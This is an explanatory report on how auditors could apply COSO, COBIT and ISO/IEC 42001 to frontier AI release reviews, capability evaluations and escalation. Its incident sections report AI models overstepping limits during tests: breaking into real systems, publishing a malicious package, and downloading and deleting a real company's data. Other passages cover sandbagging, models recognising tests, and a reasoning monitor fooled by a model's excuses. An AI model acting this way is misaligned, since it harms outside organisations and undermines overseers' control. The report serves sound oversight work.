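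Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If the model is only for internal use, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

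A Risk Report could therefore be months older than the model a customer is using. To check an individual release, an auditor would have to use a different part of the policy, which requires a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve "relevant" deployment decisions but does not define the term. The auditor would need a list of all releases and the officer's decision on each.

### What the reviewers read

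At OpenAI, staff compile automated test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard and assesses the remaining risk. For every safeguard, they choose how to measure it and what result is good enough. These choices partly make up for the vagueness of "sufficiently minimized", because an auditor can ask for the required result and the date staff chose it.

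Google prepares a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic's internal experts draft the Risk Report, which covers test results and safeguards and explains whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Other staff then check the report for gaps and weak methods.

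### Who recommends, decides and oversees

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors.

| Developer | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SAG recommends a course of action | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
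| Anthropic | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust see the Risk Report after approval. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose |
| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare the assessment and any safety case | The Launch Review forum | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term risks |

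The SAG cannot block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI's framework would also let the chief executive hand the decision to the executive in charge of the launch. Anthropic gives a safety officer a share in the decision, but its policy doesn't cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, an auditor would first need to know who sits on the forum. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and still reliant on internal judgement.

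Anthropic does the most to invite outside checks of its procedure. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether its decisions were good. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also request such a review.

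In November 2026 that condition became harder to apply. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a document placing its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy requires a model to cross the threshold, so the outside review might not be compulsory yet.

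Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They might see a release decision as the company makes it, while an auditor who arrives a year later has to rely on the company's records.

### Five objectives for the review

The three procedures have enough in common for an auditor to test all of them against the same five control objectives. In the table, a fit is "direct" if the catalogue already contains the same requirement and the auditor only has to fill in the details. A fit is "by interpretation" if the catalogue covers a broader idea and the auditor has to argue that the idea applies.

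| Control objective | COSO | COBIT | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is complete before release | Principle 12, policies and procedures: by interpretation | BAI07.05, acceptance tests and sign-off: direct | A.6.2.5, deployment: direct |
| The model reviewed is the model shipped | Principle 11, controls over technology: by interpretation | BAI07.06, release, with the records under BAI10: direct | A.6.2.4, verification and validation: by interpretation |
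| The decider is competent and independent of the launch team | Principle 4, competence, and principle 10, segregation of duties: direct | BAI07.05: by interpretation | A.4.6, human resources: by interpretation for competence, absent for independence |
| The required safeguards are in place | Principle 10, control activities: by interpretation | BAI07.05: by interpretation | A.6.2.5: direct |
| The company has recorded its reasons | Principle 13, good-quality information: by interpretation | BAI07.05: by interpretation | A.5.3, documentation of impact assessments: by interpretation |

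An auditor applying pre-release controls has to decide what counts as a release. Google requires its safeguards against misuse to reduce the risk to an acceptable level only for external releases, but for models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. The internal review matters more now because a pause on general release does not by itself stop employees from using a new model.

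Because developers change models constantly, the auditor cannot require every shipped model to be identical to one that had a full review. Google's framework allows smaller changes without a new full assessment. The auditor can reasonably test whether the company either reviewed the version it shipped or decided before the release, with reasons, that the changes did not matter.

COSO is strongest on who should decide, because it deals with authority and conflicts of interest in any kind of business. COBIT requires independent testers but lets the managers who own the process sign off, and at an AI developer those managers could be the people who want the launch. The auditor should also check who does the work that the decider relies on. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI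 says the team remains. Staff lists and the names on recent Capabilities Reports would help settle this.

**Safeguards.** Under control A.6.2.5, a company must meet its requirements before deployment, so the auditor can treat each promised safeguard as a requirement and look for proof that it was running. Anthropic's policy, for example, promises filters against chemical and biological weapons requests that are at least as robust as an earlier set. The auditor can test this by running both sets on the same attacks. OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for a model at the Critical threshold, which halts development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. When OpenAI put Astra in that category for cybersecurity in September 2026, an auditor would naturally have asked for a dated copy of the specification.

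A signature shows that someone approved a model, but not why. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. An auditor can check a few months later whether any of those conditions have occurred. For example, if the company accepted a model because nobody had found a way around its filters, and a customer then found one, there should be a record that someone reopened the decision.

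### Four releases

Consider an invented developer that released four models last year. Its procedure requires the safety officer to approve every model before launch.

The February model went live on a Tuesday, and the officer signed the approval on Thursday.

In May, testers evaluated the version of the model from the 6th. Engineers then trained the model for another week to improve its coding, and the company shipped the version from the 13th with the earlier version's test results. The officer signed on time, and the file looked complete.

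The August model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The reviewers asked whether it might leak customers' data, go offline or give customers bad advice, but not whether a customer could use it to attack a hospital.

The developer's policy required extra safeguards only if novices using a model could complete 70% of the steps in a test about making a biological weapon. Novices completed 10% without a model and 55% with the November model. Testers used the right version and tried hard to bring out its abilities. A competent officer from outside the launch team approved the release a day early and recorded the reason, that the model had not reached the threshold. The developer launched it without the extra safeguards.

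| Release | Would an auditor using COSO find the problem? | COBIT? | ISO/IEC 42001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: late approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is within scope |
| May: wrong version | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| August: people outside the customer base ignored | Only if the company's objectives cover them | Unlikely | Yes |
| November: lenient threshold | No | No | No |

COBIT is best for the May release because the auditor can follow the configuration records from the test environment to the live system. A COSO auditor could find the same problem by asking whether the results were valid for the product, but would have to think to check the version. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would find it most easily if the developer's procedure required each test report to name a version.

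Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42001 clearly requires the work missing from the August release. Its impact assessment has to cover individuals, society and foreseeable misuse, so the auditor would find that nobody had written the pages on hospitals. Under COBIT, the same release could look like a success because customers were satisfied and there was no downtime. COSO expects directors to understand what the public wants from the company, so an auditor could raise the missing work with the board, but would struggle to call it a failed control.

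The November release meets all five objectives. A COSO auditor would find that management set a precise objective and met it. Under COBIT, the model passed the acceptance criteria the company had agreed on, and under ISO/IEC 42001, the company applied its own risk criteria consistently. The auditor may well be alarmed that novices did more than five times as well with the model, but in each case the criterion is the developer's own 70% threshold. To test the threshold itself, the auditor would need a standard that the developer did not write.

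### One control in full

One control could have stopped both the February and May releases. It uses a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change in the file changes the code.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | No version of a model reaches users until an authorised person has approved it on the basis of evaluations that apply to that version |
| Control | The release system calculates fingerprints of the model's weights and of its safety filters' settings. It blocks the release unless both match a signed approval |
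| Owner | The head of release safety, who does not report to the product division. Neither the owner nor the launch team can edit a signed approval |
| Evidence | Signed approvals, evaluation reports that include fingerprints, server logs, and a list of overrides with names and reasons |
| Test of design | In a copy of the release system, submit a model with one altered weight, a model with changed filter settings and a model that nobody has approved. The system should block all three. Then check who can switch the block off |
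| Test of operation | Use the server logs to list every version that users could reach during the year. Recalculate each fingerprint from the stored files, compare it with the approval and the evaluation reports, and check that the approval came first. Examine every override |

In February, the system would have found no approval. In May, it would have found one with the wrong fingerprint.

A developer may have a good reason to evaluate a model that it will never sell. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If this version is a separate variant, its fingerprint will not match the product's, so the evaluation report should give both fingerprints and explain how engineers made one version from the other. Without that explanation, an auditor could fail a sound test, or pass a test of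 a much weaker model.

The control also ensures only that the company ships the filters the officer approved, so the auditor needs a separate control to cover how well they work.

### How far the comparison with IT goes

COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 each have two controls that directly fit the review, but COBIT is the better starting point because its practices follow the order of a release and produce records at most steps. An auditor would then add the impact assessment from ISO/IEC 42001 and COSO's rules on who may decide.

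Frontier developers should find the method familiar. OpenAI's framework already requires formal change management to secure models at the High threshold. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems, applications and infrastructure before deploying them. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and there must be a way to restore the previous state. These requirements are close to COBIT's BAI06, and extending them to model weights and safety filters would be a fairly small step.

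A hospital that installs an appointment system knows what the system should do and can test each function on a list. An AI developer also has to look for abilities that nobody asked for. A model may pass every test and still have a dangerous skill that the list left out, so clean results are weaker evidence than they would be for an ordinary IT system.

An AI model can also cause harm during testing, so a review just before release can come too late. An appointment system in a test environment is unlikely to bother anyone, but an AI model may reach systems outside it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that type after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. COBIT requires a test environment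 that cannot interact with live systems, which is the right control here. But COBIT uses it to protect the company's own operations from an unfinished product, and an auditor would have to extend it to protect everybody else's.

Restoring the previous version also helps less with a model than with the hospital's system. The hospital can restore its old system and phone the patients whose appointments it lost, but a developer who removes a model from its servers can't take back the instructions the model has already given someone.

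Finally, an AI developer's standard for an acceptable release can depend on its competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere may prevent little harm. But a hospital would not accept more lost appointments because another hospital had installed a worse system, and COBIT has no practice for checking this kind of argument. An auditor would have to test OpenAI's conditions one by one, starting with the evidence about the competitor's model.

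Industries where a failure can kill people outside the company may be better models for this part of the review. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adapts risk management principles from fields such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria and uses them to assess 12 companies' safety frameworks. Those criteria are for judging a written framework, so an auditor would have to rework them before applying them to a particular release.

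## Which controls fit the governance of capability evaluations?

A safety review depends on capability evaluations, in which testers look for the worst that a model could do. The model's specification doesn't cover this, so the catalogues' testing controls fit less well than they seem to. COBIT covers acceptance tests in BAI07, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers verification and validation in control A.6.2.4. Testers who follow either one check whether a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

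### Why a failed attempt proves little

When a bank sends 1,000 trial payments through new software, the result that matters is a single failure, but when testers tell a model 1,000 times to break into a server, it is a single success, because they hope the model always fails.

The other 999 results also differ, since each payment that arrived shows the software can handle a payment of that kind. A failed break-in may mean the model lacks the skill, but the model may also have refused, lacked a tool, run out of time or misread a badly written prompt. The failure is good evidence of inability only if the testers worked hard to rule out the other explanations, which is the purpose of elicitation.

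*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes "maximal capability evaluations". In these, testers try to find out what different people could get from a model under good conditions, including people with the resources to remove its safety restrictions. Testers often use a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) or simple retraining.

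The number of attempts matters as much as the method. Suppose a model with basic tools breaks into a test server in 5% of attempts, and better tools raise that to 20%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. With basic tools and ten attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Tools | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
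|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Better | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that ran the test once with basic tools would probably see a failure and might conclude that the model was harmless. Ten straight failures would not show that either, because a model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Testers would need 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, and that result would apply only to the tools they used.

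The right number of attempts in a capability evaluation depends on the threat. A hacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, and can easily try again unless a defender notices. A novice following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen in a laboratory may not find out for weeks, and may run out of materials. Allowing fifty attempts is therefore realistic for the hacker but probably not for the novice.

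Auditors also need to know how testers counted successes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set "at least once". That is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but it is not comparable with the model's average success rate of 59% on another of Irregular's test sets. A developer could make a model look more or less dangerous just by switching between the two measures.

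### Eight objectives for evaluations

The table rates each fit as direct, by interpretation or absent, like the one for the release review.

| Control objective | COSO | COBIT | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests every model that might be dangerous, early enough to act | Principle 9, significant changes: by interpretation | BAI06, IT changes: by interpretation | A.6.2.4, verification and validation: by interpretation |
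| The developer sets thresholds before testing | Principle 6, clear objectives: by interpretation | BAI07.03, test plan: direct | Clause 6.1.1, risk criteria: by interpretation |
| Testers try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Records show the model version and the test settings | Principle 13, good-quality information: by interpretation | BAI10, configuration: direct for the version, by interpretation for the settings | A.6.2.8, event logs: by interpretation |
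| Evaluators are independent of the launch team | Principle 10, segregation of duties: direct | BAI07.05, acceptance tests: direct | Absent |
| The test stays within its approved boundaries | Principle 11, controls over technology: by interpretation | BAI07.04, test environment: direct for the company's own live systems, by interpretation for other people's | A.5, impact assessment: by interpretation |
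| Conclusions allow for models that recognise a test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Results reach the person who decides | Principle 14, internal communication: by interpretation | BAI07.05, sign-off: by interpretation | Clause 9, management review: by interpretation |

COBIT again has the most direct fits. ISO/IEC 42001 has none, although it is the only one of the three that is entirely about AI. It requires internal auditors to be impartial, but they audit the management system, and the standard has no similar rule for the people who test models.

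**Triggers and timing.** Under COBIT's BAI06, a change begins with a request that someone approves. A dangerous ability can appear halfway through training without anyone requesting it, so the auditor has to interpret BAI06 broadly to cover it. Developers use other triggers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need testing, and many set in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment.

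The least demanding assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe, and takes days. If the new model is near a threshold, testers check whether it has particular skills that experts think attackers lack, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding assessment simulates much of an attack, for example by giving the same laboratory task to novices with and without the model. An auditor can list the year's training runs from the computing records, then check which models the developer assessed, how thoroughly, and how long before anyone started using them.

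COBIT already requires a test plan to include clear success criteria and a decision about what happens if the system fails. A developer can set thresholds for a capability evaluation in the same way, except that a high score is now the bad result. Some developers also preregister an evaluation, which means writing down the questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they begin. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria once the results are in. The Frontier Model Forum warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. A developer can therefore allow changes to the plan, as long as it dates and explains each one and keeps the original plan and the results so far. The auditor can then judge whether a change fixed a broken test or just helped the model avoid a bad result.

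A model's name does not identify a version precisely enough. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both tests. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference, but an auditor should still want to know which version a score belongs to.

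Public reports may not contain the settings used in a capability evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on listing the conditions under which testers tried to elicit dangerous abilities, even though they were among the most detailed reports of their time. An auditor should ask for internal records of the prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains that an outsider may need all of this and a nearly identical model to repeat a test. Repeating a test can reveal errors in the original or show that a slight change of wording changes the score.

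Most frontier developers keep their evaluators separate from the teams that build models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But its report advises evaluators to work closely with the engineers who do the later stages of training, because they know how to get the best performance from the model. An auditor should therefore not treat contact between the teams as a failure of independence. The launch team can suggest a better prompt, but it should not set the threshold, discard inconvenient runs or write the conclusion.

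Outside evaluators are not automatically independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. An evaluator who gets a model two days before launch will have little to report, even if the developer places no limits on what they can publish.

The person who decides on a release needs more than the headline score. A report that the model failed should include the number of attempts, the tools available and any reason to think that the testers missed something. This information can be presented at COBIT's sign-off just before launch. That is too late for an alarming result during training, so the developer has to decide separately who receives such a result and how quickly.

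### When a test reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported in July that the test environment in the first three incidents belonged to Irregular.

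Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of ready-made Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An internal research model also broke in, but stopped once it recognised that the systems were real.

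Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. COBIT's BAI07.04, extended to protect outsiders, is again the right control. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. Anthropic now asks outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

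- verify the isolation of the environment before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins
- confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way outside it
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access")
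- monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes beyond those limits

Wording matters because a false claim can mislead the model. Anthropic thinks telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to question whether the systems they found were real.

An auditor could test several of these controls in an afternoon. The auditor could try to reach an outside website from within the environment, or give the monitor a recorded run that breaks the rules and see whether it stops the run. Developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, so the auditor can also sample past runs and look for the isolation check in each.

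A sample of runs can miss incidents if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident in that set, then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. To apply COSO's completeness test, the auditor should compare the list of evaluations with an independent source, such as computing bills or the partner's own records, before choosing a sample.

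The auditor should check that each internet connection matches an approved plan, and that someone can stop the run if the model leaves its permitted targets. A flat ban on internet access would be the wrong objective. OpenAI described two kinds of test in which its own models had internet access. At Irregular, a configuration error had again opened the connection, while testers at AISI had deliberately allowed it so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

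In these incidents, models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its record and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

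The researchers also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. The 30% could mean that the newer models would also attack real systems, or only that they are willing to attack simulated ones.

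The incidents also reveal a weakness in one of the controls that Emett suggests for COSO, using one model to check another. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, so the method can work, but an auditor should test the monitor on reasoning that makes excuses for the behaviour.

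### When a test gave the models a head start

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test with a different fault. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models had to take control of its research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

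A mistake in the router's settings made the task easier than AISI intended. Zorz explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Internet access was off throughout, so the mistake put nobody outside at risk.

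The results are still strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-defended network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are slightly more informative because the model failed even with the extra access its head start gave it. But AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompts. An auditor should not let a developer cite those failures as proof that the older model is incapable of such an attack.

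Other settings also affected what the score means. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. These conditions made success easier than it would be for a member of the public attacking a real company. But no human helped the models, and better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved their results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' abilities in that environment but does not mean that a real attack would succeed at least as often.

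The tested version is fairly well documented. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, using a version that OpenAI had not yet released, and that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An auditor at OpenAI would still have to establish how that version differed from the released one.

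The error also shows why a developer should decide how to interpret its thresholds before testing. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, but it is debatable whether an attack that starts with access to internal systems is "end-to-end". OpenAI rates both models as Critical anyway, so the answer matters little here. In a closer case, a company that wanted to avoid the stricter safeguards would have an incentive to answer no.

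### Which controls would have helped?

Both configuration errors are ordinary verification failures. Verification is a poor guide to what a model can do, but it is the right way to check the model's test network, because that network does have a specification. An engineer can list the connections that should be impossible and try each one before the model starts.

| Case | Fault or limit | Closest existing control | Fit |
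|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The environment was open to the internet | COBIT BAI07.04, test environment | By interpretation, because the danger was to outsiders |
| Anthropic | No reliable check that the partner's environment was sealed | ISO/IEC 42001 A.10.3, suppliers | By interpretation |
| Anthropic | The prompts did not say which systems were in scope | COBIT BAI07.03, test plan | By interpretation |
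| Anthropic | For most evaluations, review came after the run and covered only a sample | ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | By interpretation |
| Anthropic | Models explained away signs that the systems were real | None | Absent |
| AISI | The router gave the models extra access | COBIT BAI07.04, with configuration records under BAI10 | Direct |
| AISI | The older model's failures may reflect too little time or poor prompts | None | Absent |

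The existing controls cover the test environment and the people around it fairly well, but not how the model responds to being tested or how much a failure proves. An auditor using the catalogues could have prevented the break-ins by insisting on isolation, but would still have had no criterion for judging whether the evaluation's result was trustworthy.

### Do newer testing standards fill the gaps?

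ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) has published Part 2, which applies the software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI systems and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. Because it starts from software testing, it should help an auditor more with planning and documenting tests than with elicitation. Part 3, which ISO (2026) lists as a draft, covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. It may be useful for checking test environments, but verification and validation fit dangerous capabilities badly.

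Part 7 looks more promising. It covers red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to ISO, its scope includes how to identify risks, set objectives and plan the attacks. A good red team has the persistence that elicitation requires. However, an auditor cannot yet use Part 7 as settled criteria, because the German standards body DIN still lists it as a work item, begun in April 2025, on its project page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The same is true of Part 8, on assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text, which will build on Part 7 and which ISO lists as a working-group draft.

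The Frontier Model Forum's reports contain much more about elicitation, but they describe what developers do and might do, often saying that developers "may" take a step or that "some" already do. The 2025 report on outside assessments states that frontier capability evaluations had no technical standards, and that the resulting inconsistency made results hard to compare. It also puts off matching its terms to established ones, such as verification and validation, until a later publication. If a developer followed the reports selectively, an auditor would struggle to call any omission a breach.

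Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and work by the AI Security Institute provide enough to write the missing control objective on elicitation. The Forum advises testers to match their effort to what a realistic attacker could manage, given the attacker's resources and alternatives. The Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. The objective could be that a developer concludes a model is below a threshold only after testers have made at least as much effort as the attackers the developer is worried about could make.

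To meet it, the developer would describe those attackers before testing and set a minimum number of attempts, budget and set of tools for each. Someone outside the test team would read a sample of failed runs and separate real inability from refusals, broken tools and bad prompts. The conclusion would also need an expiry date, because people often find better ways to use a model in the months after its release.

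An auditor could test the design by asking cybersecurity or biology specialists whether the described attackers are realistic. The auditor could test operation by having someone repeat a few failed challenges with twice the attempts and better tools. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate and the developer reported 10%. If the repeat gives 12%, the original effort was probably adequate. If it gives 45%, the developer stopped too early, and the model may need safeguards it lacks.

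Control objectives are harder to write for models that recognise a test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and notes that an unexpectedly low score can be a warning sign, but it does not say how much checking is enough. Making the test more realistic helps, but this conflicts with isolating it, because a network without an internet connection or real users is easy to recognise as artificial.

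For now, an auditor could require the developer to record when a model's reasoning mentions being tested, repeat some runs with those clues removed or altered, and report any difference to the decision-maker. Anthropic's edited reruns of Mythos 5 show that this is practical but limited. A model does not always state its reasons, and Anthropic could draw only weak inferences about what the model's internal activity meant.

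## Which controls fit escalation?

An alarming evaluation result does little good unless someone escalates it beyond the people who ran the test. The three catalogues cover reporting channels and incident records well, but none sets a deadline in hours or days or gives a named person the power to stop a model.

### Four routes for a warning

An auditor should test four escalation routes separately, because a company can be good at one and bad at another. The times below are starting points for discussion, except those set by law.

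| Route | What must happen | Who needs to know | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's concern | Someone outside the employee's line of management investigates and replies | A safety officer, or an independent director if the concern is about senior managers | Within a day if the danger is live, otherwise within weeks |
| A test result past a capability threshold | The developer applies the safeguards in its framework, or stops, before going further | Whoever can halt the training run or release, then the board | The same day, and before the model gets more users or more access |
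| An incident in use | Staff stop the model, keep the logs and warn anyone affected | The heads of security and safety, and the affected organisation | Minutes to stop the model, days at most to give the warning |
| A report to government | The company files an accurate report and corrects it if the facts change | The agency that the law names, and any agency that the incident affected | By the legal deadline, or sooner if people are in danger |

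"In use" has to include training, testing and internal use. A developer that counted only incidents involving customers would have missed both cases below.

The next table matches the routes to the catalogues, using the same ratings as for the other two processes.

| Route | COSO | COBIT | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's concern | Principle 14, internal communication: direct | DSS02, requests and incidents: by interpretation | A.3.3, reporting of concerns: direct |
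| A test result past a threshold | Principle 3, authority, and principle 14: by interpretation | DSS02: by interpretation | Clause 9, management review: by interpretation |
| An incident in use | Principle 17, deficiencies: by interpretation | DSS02, and DSS03, problems: direct | A.8.4, communication of incidents, and clause 10.2, corrective action: direct for users, by interpretation for other victims |
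| A report to government | Principle 15, communication with outsiders: by interpretation | EDM05, stakeholder engagement, and MEA03, compliance with external requirements: direct | A.8.5, information for interested parties: by interpretation |

COSO and ISO/IEC 42001 both have good controls for escalating employees' concerns. COSO calls for a separate channel for reports that staff can't safely take to their manager, and its principle 2 calls for an independent board, which can hear a complaint about the chief executive. In ISO/IEC 42001, the guidance for control A.3.3 advises companies to offer confidentiality or anonymity, protect people from reprisals, and give the staff who run the channel the power to investigate and resolve concerns.

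COBIT is strongest on incidents. Under DSS02, a company defines types of incident and rules for escalating the major ones, then records each incident and tracks it until it is closed. DSS03 covers underlying causes. If a developer's models accessed outside websites five times in a month, staff could close all five incidents under DSS02, but DSS03 would still require them to find out why the test network was open. ISO/IEC 42001's clause 10.2 similarly requires a company to correct a nonconformity, deal with its consequences, consider its cause and check that the fix worked.

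However, DSS02 exists mainly to get users back to work. When a model breaks into someone else's server, the developer's own service may still be running normally, so staff might never open an incident. An auditor should check that the company's list of incident types includes harm to outsiders.

A.8.3 is titled "external reporting", but it covers only reports of harm that outsiders make to the company. A.8.5 is a better match for the company's reports to a government because, under it, the company works out what it has to report and to whom. COBIT goes further by having the company track the laws that apply to it and check that it complies (MEA03), and by having the board make sure that someone validates and approves mandatory reports (EDM05).

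The escalation controls in these frameworks are least suited to test results that cross a threshold. Such a result is not a control deficiency under COSO or a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001, because the test worked as intended. Management reviews under clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 take place at planned intervals, possibly only once a year, so they may come too late to escalate the result.

### Who can stop the run?

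COSO calls for "timely" reporting of deficiencies. COBIT's example metrics include the share of incidents that staff resolve within an agreed period, but the company sets that period itself. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on concerns refers to an appropriate time frame. An auditor can't fail a developer under any of these for taking a month, unless the developer has set itself a shorter limit.

The catalogues are no more specific about stopping a model. All three require clear responsibilities, so an auditor can insist on knowing who can stop a training run. But an organisation could name a committee that meets once a month without violating a clause in any of them. The bodies that decide on releases are too slow for this job, since a training run can go wrong at any hour.

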